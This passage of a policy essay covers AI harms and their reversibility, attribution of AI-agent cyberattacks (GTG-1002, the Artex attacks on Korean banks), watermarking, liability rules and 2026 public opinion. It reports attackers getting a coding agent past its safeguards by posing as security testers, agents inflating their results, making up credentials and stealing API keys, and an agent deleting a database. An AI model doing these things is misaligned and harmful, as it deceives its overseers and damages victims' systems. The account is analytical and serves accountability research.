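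Both programs ran out of easy targets partly because they relied on a few known weaknesses. An AI agent that could find new weaknesses as it spread would not run out so soon, so the steady doubling in the example might stay accurate for longer. But WannaCry also shows that much of the damage can be avoided. Microsoft had published a fix for the weakness two months earlier, and computers with the fix installed could not be infected this way.

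### The case for resilience

Most of the successful repairs described above relied on something people had arranged in advance, such as a saved version or a refund rule. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) want governments to centre their AI policy on this kind of preparation. The two computer scientists expect AI to spread through society gradually, as earlier technologies did. They use "resilience" to mean measures people take in advance to limit the damage from a harm.

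Narayanan and Kapoor argue that regulators cannot establish most of AI's risks before people use it, so rules based on predictions will often miss them. Lawsuits afterwards help somewhat, but it may be unclear what caused the harm. Because of this uncertainty, the two favor preparing for many kinds of shocks. Their recommendations include early warning systems, mandatory reporting of failures, protection for whistleblowers and help for defenders who want to use AI themselves. They think most of these measures would be useful however AI develops.

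The alternative is to keep powerful AI in a few hands, for example by licensing developers or banning open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor call this nonproliferation and doubt that anyone could enforce it, because many organisations already know how to build capable models and the cost keeps falling. They also think it would be dangerous, because a single flaw could affect everybody if everybody relied on the same few models.

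*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) points to the history of computer worms. These did billions of dollars of damage, and people responded by making software safer, paying researchers to report weaknesses and installing fixes more promptly, without restricting who could own a computer. WannaCry partly weakens this argument, because a fix existed but many hospitals had not installed it. Resilience requires thousands of organisations to do such routine work on time. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended, and that the American government has a weak record on this kind of work.

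Narayanan and Kapoor recommend cautiously encouraging the release of open-weight models, which gives defenders and researchers access to good models, and being ready to change course if AI develops differently from what they expect. But this policy is harder to adjust than it sounds, because a government that changes its mind can stop only future releases. Each release of a more capable model makes a mistake harder to correct. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a ban would gain only a few months, since open models are that close behind closed ones. That is fair for abilities that open models will soon have anyway, though a few months could matter a great deal if they let hospitals install a fix.

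*AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects more broadly that effects which are gradual at first may not stay gradual. Its writer still thinks the policy conclusions of the view it criticizes may be right. If AI is not a normal technology, it is even more important for defenders to keep up.

### Too early to know, too late to change

Resilience works best against shocks, because people notice them, and is more difficult against slow change. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology when it is new, but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. This is now called the Collingridge dilemma.

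*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) explains Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. By the time everybody could see it, towns, jobs and fuel supplies had come to depend on the car.

The Collingridge dilemma connects the claims about speed and permanence better than the everyday argument does. If people come to depend on AI faster than they learn about its effects, they may have little time to act between discovering a problem and being unable to fix it. Shen (2026), in *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma's Policy Dimension*, argues that AI makes the dilemma worse for this and other reasons, including that the systems are hard to see inside and that failures can spread between them.

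Collingridge responded to the dilemma by recommending decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can both discover and fix a mistake quickly and cheaply. A company that updates a model on its own machines can come close to this, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Once a model's weights have been released, mistakes cannot be fixed quickly and cheaply. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), list his other remedies, including keeping several technical options available so that nobody relies on just one. That advice closely resembles the economists' case for option value.

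Croy objects that being able to correct mistakes costs money, and that Collingridge gives no way of deciding how much to spend. Someone in 1908 who could not foresee air pollution could not have worked out how much monitoring it was worth. The mistakes might also turn out to be trivial. Croy suggests that developers pursue several approaches at once and ensure that at least some are easy to correct.

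He also thinks that most technologies fall somewhere between complete ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. That seems true of AI in late 2026. Several agents have broken into other organisations' systems, so it is clear why agents should be strongly separated from live systems. People know far less about how AI will affect jobs or politics over 20 years.

### Losing the means of repair

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the most serious argument for irreversible harm in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people could lose their influence over society through a long series of ordinary decisions, each of which made sense to whoever made it, even if no AI escapes and no disaster occurs.

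Kulveit and colleagues start by asking why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people deliberately steer them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Another is that economies and governments need people. Employers need workers, who then spend their wages as customers. States need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives rulers a reason to keep the public reasonably content. They think people overlook this second reason because they have never lived without it.

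If AI systems become better and cheaper than people at nearly all work, companies and states need people less. A company that keeps human staff loses business to one that doesn't. A state that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies has less reason to listen to citizens. These changes reinforce one another, because companies that grow rich from AI can use their money to influence laws and public opinion. People might be comfortable for a long time while this happens, since the economy could be growing quickly.

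Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people's loss of influence could be "effectively irreversible", and they think it could even end in extinction. Unlike the harms in the table, this one would take away the money, votes and bargaining power that people would use to repair it. A hospital with locked files can still hire technicians, and a fraud victim can still complain to a bank. Oppressive governments of the past depended on people's work and eventually failed if they neglected people too badly, but a government that did not need people might not fail for that reason.

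Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways in which one change encourages the next, but hardly any in which a change provokes people to oppose it. Jedlička points out that people act on what they expect as well as on what has happened. For example, customers who believe that a bank will fail can bring it down by withdrawing their savings. Fear of AI could therefore change how AI develops long before it made people powerless. The rise in American opposition to nearby data centres during 2026 is a small example.

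This is a strong objection to the idea that disempowerment is inevitable. It does less to show that people could reverse disempowerment at a late stage, because resistance works only while employers and governments still need the people who resist. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of the objection. They expect people to notice disempowerment, but think competition between companies and countries will make it hard for them to agree to hold back.

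There is also much less evidence for this scenario than for harms like a leaked medical record or a fatal crash. Kulveit and colleagues describe how it could happen but do not measure it happening. They note that workers' share of American income has stayed at around 60% for more than a century, through the arrival of electricity, cars and computers. A lasting fall in that share as AI spread would be some evidence that they were right, and it could come while people still had the wages and votes to respond.

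## Can harm be traced to an AI system, and to someone responsible?

Jason Lemkin knew which agent had deleted his database and which company had made it, because he had been instructing the agent himself. Many victims know much less. A customer whose bank leaks her address may never learn whether a person or an AI agent took it, or where the thief lives.

Each of the three questions that make up attribution depends on different evidence.

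| Question | Useful evidence | When it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| What technically caused the harm? | Login records, copies of harmful files, the damaged machines | The victim kept no records, or the attacker erased them |
| Was an AI system involved, and which one? | The agent's saved sessions, the model company's logs, marks in pictures or text | The attacker ran the model privately and nobody found his machine |
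| Who is answerable? | Account and payment records, contracts, liability law | The attacker used a stolen account, or lives where the police cannot reach him |

### NotPetya

Attributing cyberattacks was slow and incomplete before AI agents existed. On 27 June 2017 a program called NotPetya began spreading through an update to Ukrainian accounting software and wiping computers. Within days, engineers worked out how it spread. It displayed a ransom demand but was designed to disrupt rather than make money.

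Britain and the United States publicly blamed Russia in February 2018, nearly eight months after the NotPetya attack. According to the UK Foreign Office's *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks*, Britain's cybersecurity centre thought the Russian military was "almost certainly responsible". TASS's *Russian embassy calls UK Foreign Office's accusations an attempt to demonize Russia* (2018) reported the embassy's reply that the accusation was "not backed by any evidence". The governments had published little of their evidence, so most people couldn't check the claim and had to decide whom to trust.

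In October 2020 an American grand jury charged six Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya and other cyberattacks. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* put the losses of just three victims at nearly $1 billion. All six officers lived in Russia, and no court has tried them. Just Security's *The Latest GRU Indictment* called the charges a failure as a deterrent.

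Identifying the culprit even caused trouble for one victim, the drug company Merck. It claimed about $1.4 billion from its insurers, who refused to pay because their policies excluded acts of war. Merck won in the New Jersey courts and settled with the remaining insurers in early 2024.

### What a model's maker can see

A company that runs a model on its own machines can record every instruction and reply, along with the user's account, payment details and internet address. The victim of an attack has no comparable records. In *AI is knocking on banks’ doors*, Lee Kwang-hyung points out that a bank can examine logins and information requests but cannot readily see what an attacker told an AI system to do.

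The best-known attack that a model company found through its own records is the espionage campaign Anthropic labelled GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the company noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025. The attackers had got Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to help them by presenting their work as legitimate security testing. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) summarises the main claims: the attackers targeted about 30 organisations, Claude did 80–90% of the work, and Anthropic had "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible.

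These claims rest on different kinds of evidence. Anthropic could read the attackers' sessions, so it was very well placed to know that they had used Claude and roughly how much of the work they had left to it. It could not see a government giving orders, so it must have inferred the Chinese state's role from clues such as the choice of targets. It published too little for anyone else to repeat that reasoning.

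Outsiders could check very little of the rest. Anthropic did not name the victims. It also left out the internet addresses and file fingerprints that security companies usually publish so others can search their own networks, and several security researchers complained about this. Anthropic had a commercial reason to show how capable Claude was, but admitting that spies had used it was also embarrassing.

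Even complete logs can be misleading, because they record what an agent claimed to have done. Anthropic found that Claude sometimes overstated its results and made up login details that did not work. In autumn 2026, Amazon's decoy computers captured records from hacking agents. According to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks on Banks*, Amazon could not verify the successes that the agents reported on other people's systems.

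Account records can also lead to the wrong person. The agents that Amazon recorded searched for keys to commercial AI models and used the stolen keys to pay for more searches, so anyone tracing the payments would first have reached another victim. The security firm Straiker claimed that attackers had used AI agents against more than 400 financial organisations in Latin America. Business Today's *AI agents powered by Claude, Grok, Kimi allegedly target 400 banks* reports that Anthropic cancelled a compromised credential the attackers had used, but that nobody had independently verified Straiker's findings for all the alleged targets.

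The developer of an open-weight model may have no records of its use, because someone who downloads the weights and runs them on their own computer sends the developer nothing. Records of the sessions, if any exist, are on that computer, and investigators have to find it before the user wipes it. If the user rents computing power instead, the rental company may know who paid but not necessarily what the model was doing.

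A careful criminal can therefore avoid the best source of evidence by settling for a somewhat weaker model. So the public's claim that AI harm can't be traced is more plausible for planned crimes than for accidents, since a business whose customer-service agent goes wrong rarely has a reason to hide which model it used.

### The bank attacks of October 2026

The attacks on South Korean financial companies in autumn 2026 show how much investigators can learn from a careless attacker. By 5 October, seven companies had reported leaks affecting more than 67,000 people, according to The Korea Times' *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (2026). Investigators found traces of Artex on a server that the attackers had probably used. Artex is a free Chinese program that connects AI models to tools for breaking into networks. An official thought it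 "highly likely" that the attackers had used Artex, but Mint's *South Korea bank hacks* reported that the authorities had not established that AI carried out the attacks.

Much stronger evidence came two days later, in CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). The attacker had left folders on his servers open to anyone who found them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*, they held saved Claude Code sessions, Artex's settings, and instructions in Chinese telling a model how to test networks for weaknesses. Artex had relied mainly on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The attacker probably reached that model through a reseller or a relay service, according to The Paypers' *ARTEX agentic tool used in attacks on Korean banks*, so DeepSeek may not have known who the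 customer was.

This is good evidence that at least one attacker used AI extensively, but weaker evidence about how much of each break-in the AI carried out, and it doesn't cover every victim. By 28 October, 20 companies had been affected, and The Korea Times' *Bithumb, Mirae Asset, Daishin join growing list of cyberattack victims* (2026) still described the use of AI as "suspected". Even the technical facts took time to establish. One brokerage had to review more than 60,000 signals disguised as ordinary requests before it could confirm a leak, and KB Kookmin Bank raised its count of affected people from 119 to 2,210.

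The attacker's identity is even less certain. CrowdStrike had "moderate confidence" that the attacker spoke Chinese and wanted money. In one session, the user asked for a CV for a 26-year-old security researcher in southern China. CrowdStrike thought the details probably belonged to the attacker but could not confirm this. When a reporter rang a phone number from CrowdStrike's report, the man who answered knew nothing about the matter, according to The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools*.

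Later in October, South Korean regulators detected more than 4.4 million attempts to scan financial systems for openings, mostly from North Korean internet addresses. An official warned that attackers can manipulate addresses or route traffic through other countries. There may also have been several attackers. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) found that a "variety of malicious cyber actors" had used Artex since August. Traces of Artex on a server are therefore of little help in identifying the attacker.

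The developer of Artex denied responsibility for crimes committed with it and removed it from the code-sharing site GitHub (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*), but copies are still circulating.

People can also suspect AI when it had nothing to do with the harm. The FBI issued its warning on 13 November, during a run of outages that hit Microsoft 365, American air traffic and several large banks. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) found no evidence connecting any of the outages to Artex, and technical faults explained several of them. Someone who read about the warning and the outages on the same day could easily have assumed they were connected.

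Police can still catch criminals who use AI. In October South Korean police arrested the alleged leader of a gang accused of using generative AI to hack about 90 organisations and steal 8.2 million records. They had already caught six others. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seven arrested for using generative AI to hack 90 organizations* reports that police made all seven arrests within four months of starting the investigation, and used AI to search the logs. The gang was blackmailing its victims by email and telephone, and criminals who have to contact their victims and collect money leave evidence unrelated to AI.

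### Number plates for agents

Investigators would depend less on criminals' mistakes if agents carried identifiers, somewhat like the number plates on cars. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) gives the example of an agent that shops and collects recommendations for its user on many websites, then malfunctions and starts flooding them with spam. Each website can block the agent by cancelling its access key, but the agent can continue elsewhere. An identifier would let the websites report the same agent even if its owner wasn't paying attention.

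*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Alan Chan and colleagues, suggests including identifiers in incident reports and building ways to reverse an agent's actions, such as mistaken payments. It leaves open which organisation should respond when somebody runs an agent on their own computer.

The identifier has to be specific enough to tell one agent from another. In the attack on Hugging Face, the model's name would not have distinguished one of OpenAI's agents from the hundreds of others. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a separate, lasting identifier for every copy of an agent. It also recommends logs of each action and each message between agents, so that investigators can find where a chain of events went wrong.

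*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) uses the Hugging Face attack to explain why good logs may not be enough. Hugging Face had records of the break-in and OpenAI had records of the test that produced it, but Hugging Face could not tell from the attack traffic which company to call. That helps explain why several days passed before anyone knew whose agents they were. The paper proposes a standard procedure for a victim to send details of what it saw to the AI company, which then looks up the session responsible. Under this procedure, agents would not have to reveal their owners to every website they visited.

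These schemes would work best for tracing harm to careless owners and honest companies. A criminal can leave the identifier off, just as a getaway driver can remove his number plates. But plates are still useful, partly because a car without them looks suspicious. Similarly, if most legitimate agents carried identifiers, a bank could refuse or slow down requests from agents that didn't.

### Marks on pictures and text

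A harmful fake picture or false article may contain evidence that AI made it. One method attaches a digitally signed label to the file, recording which program produced it. Anyone can check that nobody has altered the label, but a screenshot doesn't copy it, and websites often remove it. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded a labelled AI video to eight platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that it was artificial.

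Another method hides a watermark in the content. For text, a secret key can divide the possible next words into two halves, "green" and "red", with a new division at each step. The model then slightly favours green words. A reader sees nothing unusual, but someone with the key can detect the watermark by counting the green words.

In 200 words of ordinary text, about 100 will be green, and chance usually shifts the total by only about seven. At least 140 green words would turn up by chance less than once in ten million such passages. In a 20-word message, at least 14 green words (the same proportion) would turn up by chance about once in 17 messages, so watermarks work badly on short texts. Rewording a long text also weakens the watermark, because only about half the new words will be green.

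Image watermarks survive cropping and compression better than labels do, but a determined attacker can remove them. *UnMarker*, a 2025 paper by Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner, described a program that does this without the watermark's key. The program cut the detection rate for the most robust watermarks tested to 43% or less.

A watermark is good evidence that a particular company's model produced the content, but it doesn't show who asked for it. A missing watermark proves very little, because the picture may be real, someone may have removed the mark, or the picture may have come from an open-weight model whose user switched the watermark off.

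### Genuine evidence that people call fake

Convincing fakes also help people deny real evidence. Once the public knows that anyone can fake a recording, a guilty person can dismiss a genuine one as fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this the "liar's dividend". In 2023, Tesla's lawyers made a similar argument in a lawsuit over a fatal crash. They would not confirm that Elon Musk had made certain recorded statements about the company's driver-assistance system, saying that he was a frequent target of deepfakes. The judge called the argument "deeply troubling" and rejected it.

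Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether such denials work in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024). In five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, people learned of a real political scandal, and some then read a statement in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation. The denial won back some support and worked better than an apology or silence when the scandal was described in text, but it made little difference when people saw a video.

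The video result is reassuring, but the researchers ran the experiments between 2020 and 2022, before anyone could make a realistic video by typing a sentence. People who have since seen many convincing fakes may find the same denial more believable. The liar's dividend would then make attribution harder even where AI had no part in the harm, because investigators would first have to prove that their evidence was real.

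### The responsibility gap

Even when investigators know exactly what happened and which model was involved, it may seem unfair to blame anyone, because nobody intended or foresaw the harm. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behavior. A machine that learns from experience follows rules its maker never wrote, and its user cannot predict it either. Neither has enough control to deserve the blame, and blaming the machine would be pointless. Matthias thought society would have to give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

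His condition about control seems too strict. A dog owner cannot predict whom her dog will bite, but she knows that dogs sometimes bite and she decides whether to keep hers on a lead. Similarly, a company cannot foresee a particular mistake by its chatbot, but it knows that chatbots make mistakes, so it can be responsible for putting one in a job where a mistake would be dangerous.

Courts can also hold someone responsible for harm without finding them at fault. Under strict liability, they can make even a careful manufacturer pay for injuries from a defective product. Employers likewise pay for many of their employees' mistakes. Lawmakers can apply the same approach to AI by deciding in advance who pays, without settling what anyone intended or whether a machine can intend anything.

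Sometimes courts don't need a new rule to hold someone responsible. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and awarded Moffatt about C$812, without having to establish why the chatbot had produced the answer.

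But the person or company that has to pay for harm may not be the one that deserves the blame. After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, investigators found that its sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the crash and that its software had kept changing how it classified her. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, while Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

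The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls someone in Vasquez's position a "moral crumple zone" because the nearest human takes the blame for a system she only partly controlled. In Herzberg's case, the cause and the system were known and a person was convicted, but people can still reasonably doubt that the right party answered for her death. This doubt differs from the public's fear that nobody will be responsible, and better records would not resolve it.

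### The rules in force

As of late 2026, reporting rules cover only some AI incidents. Since January, California has required the largest AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, where agents attacked a company but hurt nobody, may well not count. New York's law, which has a 72-hour deadline, takes effect in January 2027.

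Since August 2025, the European Union has required makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to its AI Office. Similar duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to start in August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them to December 2027 or later. Older laws apply in the meantime. For example, a European company that leaks personal data must usually tell the regulator within 72 hours, whether or not AI was involved.

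Liability law is changing too. A California law in force since January 2026 bars companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that it acted autonomously. This rules out the kind of defence Air Canada tried. EU countries must apply a new product liability directive to products sold after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so an injured person does not have to prove that the maker was careless. She normally has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but a court can presume this if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and her claim is likely to be true.

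The directive makes opaque models much less of an obstacle, since the victim no longer has to explain what happened inside one. It covers injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not purely financial losses. It also exempts free open-source software developed outside any business. The victim of a program like the free version of Artex would usually have to pursue the attacker, and liability rules don't help if nobody can find him.

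### Do people expect anyone to answer for AI's mistakes?

The most direct survey evidence is old and comes from a British survey that the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published in 2023. In it, 47% of respondents worried that it would be hard to know who was responsible when AI made a mistake. The survey asked about particular uses of AI, so the figure does not show that people generally believe all AI harm is untraceable.

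The institutes surveyed 3,513 people for a new edition in late 2024, and 72% said that laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62%. The increase suggests that more people want someone held accountable, but people can want this without expecting that nobody will be held responsible for mistakes. No survey from 2026 seems to have repeated the question about responsibility, so it is hard to tell whether the Hugging Face and bank attacks changed people's answers.

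Many people in the 960-person American study thought that governments and companies *should* deal with AI's risks. Someone can think this and still fear that a company will blame its chatbot, or that a thief in another country will never appear in court.

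## What do people want done, and what do they do themselves?

Most Americans want AI companies to meet outside safety standards. Most also want development to slow down, but far fewer want it to stop. People are less cautious in their own lives than these opinions suggest, and many who worry about AI use it every day.

### Slow down or stop?

In late September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans what AI companies should do about the pace of development. Thirty per cent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Egyptian news report on the same poll, adds that 14% wanted the current pace to continue and 5% wanted companies to speed up. Quinnipiac also found that 86% supported making companies meet independent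 safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% were opposed.

In a 2025 survey sponsored by the Future of Life Institute, just under two-thirds of respondents supported an immediate pause. This differs from the 30% mostly because respondents rated each policy separately. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the polling firm's report on the survey, shows that nearly three-quarters of them supported slow, heavily regulated development. The two shares add up to well over 100%, so at least a third of respondents must have supported both.

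AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters that shows more directly how people's answers depend on the alternatives they are offered. AIPI, a think tank that favours stricter rules for AI, asked the same people to choose between pairs of three policies: leaving AI systems unregulated, requiring safety measures for the most advanced models, and temporarily banning the building of anything more powerful than today's systems.

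| Choice offered | Preferred | Rejected | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or no regulation | Ban, 63% | No regulation, 17% | 19% |
| Safety rules or no regulation | Safety rules, 78% | No regulation, 8% | 14% |
| Safety rules or ban | Safety rules, 66% | Ban, 21% | 13% |

Voters prefer a ban by more than three to one in the first row and reject it by more than three to one in the last, so a campaigner on either side could truthfully claim public support by publishing only one row. Most people apparently want rules, and would accept a ban if the only alternative were no rules at all.

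Support is higher still when a question mentions no costs. In AIPI's survey, 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", and 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. When AIPI described a formal safety review for new models and gave the arguments on both sides, 65% supported it. The review is a different proposal, so the wording may not explain the whole gap.

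More than one pollster has found demand for regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in June and July that 68% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 8% thought it had done too much. The 68% was hardly higher than in spring, while opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%.

### Is the reason a fear of permanent harm?

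None of these polls asked people who want a slowdown for their main reason. The nearest evidence comes from Bryson Gillette, which asked whether various risks were good reasons not to develop AI. For "superhuman" AI, 66% considered systems becoming impossible to control a good reason, 66% human extinction and 65% power passing to whoever builds the technology. For AI that merely matches skilled professionals, 64% considered systems pursuing their goals in harmful ways a good reason and 61% mass unemployment.

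These results are too close together to show which worry matters most. People may have had all these worries, or they may have disliked the technology and accepted every argument against it. But they did not reject arguments in its favour, because 83% called curing diseases a good reason to build professional-level AI.

In the AP-NORC poll of September 2026, Americans were about as likely to want the government to protect workers as to want it to keep AI under human control. When people have to choose, jobs seem to come first. *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, reports that voters lean towards economic disruption over loss of human control as the greater worry, but gives no percentages.

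People also bring up jobs without prompting. Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future* (2026) describes a February survey of 1,741 voters. Asked how AI would change things over the next five years, about one in five of those who answered mentioned lost jobs or wealth going to the technology's owners. One woman called AI "a can of worms we've opened that we can't close", then predicted massive layoffs and growing inequality. Worry about jobs can therefore include a belief that the technology itself cannot be undone.

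People oppose data centres for more ordinary reasons, which concern the building and could apply to an aluminium smelter too. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026) reports that 65% of Americans opposed a data centre in their community in Quinnipiac's March poll, with 72% citing electricity costs and 64% water use.

AIPI's survey suggests that people oppose data centres partly because AI is unregulated, not just because of the local effects. When the alternative was a local data centre and no regulation of AI, 57% preferred to keep data centres out. Only 38% did when the alternative included safety rules for AI, even though the rules would not have reduced the data centre's use of water or electricity. But AIPI's description of the rules also mentioned retraining for workers, so the results can't separate fear of dangerous systems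 from fear for jobs.

Fear of irreversible harm may therefore be one of several reasons people want a slowdown, but nothing in the polls suggests it is the main one. A pollster could learn more by asking people who want a slowdown whether they would still want it if nobody lost a job because of AI.

### Using AI while worrying about it

King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports a June survey of 2,055 UK adults in which 42%, including some people with a positive view of AI, said they deliberately limit how much they use it. The most common reason was concern about privacy, security and compliance with rules (29%), followed by a preference for working the way they already do (22%).

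Neither reason has much to do with catastrophe, as we should expect even if many of these people fear one. Someone who keeps her medical history out of a chatbot protects that history, but she does almost nothing to prevent an AI system from attacking a power station. People therefore have much more reason to refuse when they want to avoid private harms than when they want to prevent a catastrophe.

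People are especially wary of AI that acts on its own. In December 2025 YouGov asked 1,187 British adults which tasks they would never trust AI with. The most common choice, at 72%, was acting on their behalf without prior approval for each action. Fewer chose making political decisions (66%) or operating a vehicle without human oversight (62%).

Most Britons seem to want to approve each action an AI agent takes, a sensible limit given that many agents already offer this safeguard. The survey cannot show whether they would keep it switched on. People who want to approve every step may change their minds after forty requests in an afternoon. In another YouGov survey that week, 37% of British adults said they had not used AI in the past year.

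Worry does not seem to keep people away from AI altogether. Rutgers found that 72% of American adults had used at least one major AI tool by summer 2026, up from 50% in late 2024. Among daily users, 48% called themselves worried, compared with half of all adults. Yet fewer than one in ten Americans would let AI make final decisions on matters such as hiring, loans or parole without human supervision. Many people apparently accept AI as a tool but object when it takes over decisions.

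People who use AI can still be worried about it. Some have little choice. In the Rutgers survey, 31% of employed adults said their job required them to use it. Others may think that AI benefits them and that the harm they fear will happen whether they use it or not, much as someone worried about climate change may still drive to work.

### Why people feel that nothing can be done

Some people feel they cannot avoid AI even when they want to. In the Change Research survey, a man under 35 complained that Google adds AI to every search and said, "It's forced upon me." A woman had changed her search engine and email provider to get away from AI. In the King's College London survey, 70% thought avoiding exposure to AI would be difficult or impossible.

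Others feel unable to affect where the technology is going. Ron Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver who said he could do nothing to control AI, told the same reporters, "It's going to evolve." Bryson Gillette's results suggest that many Americans would agree with him. About two-thirds expected somebody to develop superhuman AI, and only 23% expected the government or technical limits to prevent it. Yet 64% thought that nobody should ever build it, or that developers should first confirm they can control it and make it safe.

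Theusch is probably right that one truck driver cannot change what OpenAI builds, but other people can influence AI development. OpenAI, for example, paused some of its own training twice in 2026. Resignation can also become self-fulfilling, because politicians have less reason to act on a worry when nobody expects them to.

People do act when they have a direct say. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that 43 American cities voted in November 2026 to restrict data centres. A data centre needs land and local permission, so residents have a chance to refuse it, but they get no vote on whether a company trains its next model. This may be partly why opposition to AI has concentrated on data centres.

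### Whom people trust to act

In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither (Pointer, 2026, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*). The Los Angeles Times reported that 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI.

Most people don't trust companies with AI either. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Gallup found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025.

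Most people also doubt the government they want to step in. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63% of registered voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. This is consistent with wanting more regulation, since people can see a need for it without trusting the government to meet that need. That distrust may help explain why *independent* standards are so popular.

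On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on AI safety at the White House. It is voluntary and relies largely on measures such as internal and external audits, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself, and the accord leaves safety mainly to the companies, whose leaders three-quarters of Americans distrust. In AIPI's June survey, 65% preferred a compulsory government review of advanced models before release and 22% preferred a voluntary one. The survey came before the accord, so it did not measure opinion of the accord's terms.

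Street protests appear to have been small. The Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) includes a photograph of a small group holding signs outside New York City Hall before a council hearing on AI safety. At the start of December, a group called Irreplaceable launched a campaign costing at least a million dollars to halt all development of the most advanced AI. The group modeled it on the 1980s campaign to freeze the number of nuclear weapons.

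### After the midterm elections

The Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress.

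In Texas and Ohio, Democrats who campaigned on unease about data centres defeated sitting Republicans. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) interprets these wins as a warning to politicians who side with the AI industry. But the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and a pollster who asks whether AI mattered invites people to say it did. The results show that opposing the industry did not prevent these candidates from winning, but they don't show that it made them win.

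The record of the two main AI campaign funds is just as hard to interpret. Public First (not the polling firm of that name) wants stricter regulation and gets part of its money from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It spent more than $63 million, and 10 of the 17 candidates it backed won. Leading the Future, which wants lighter rules, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won. Many of them were running in safe seats, so the fund's higher success rate is weak evidence of what voters think of AI.

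By early December lawmakers had proposed many bills but had not agreed on which should become law. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would require developers to report incidents and undergo independent audits. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems. Other bills would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the agents' operators and developers.

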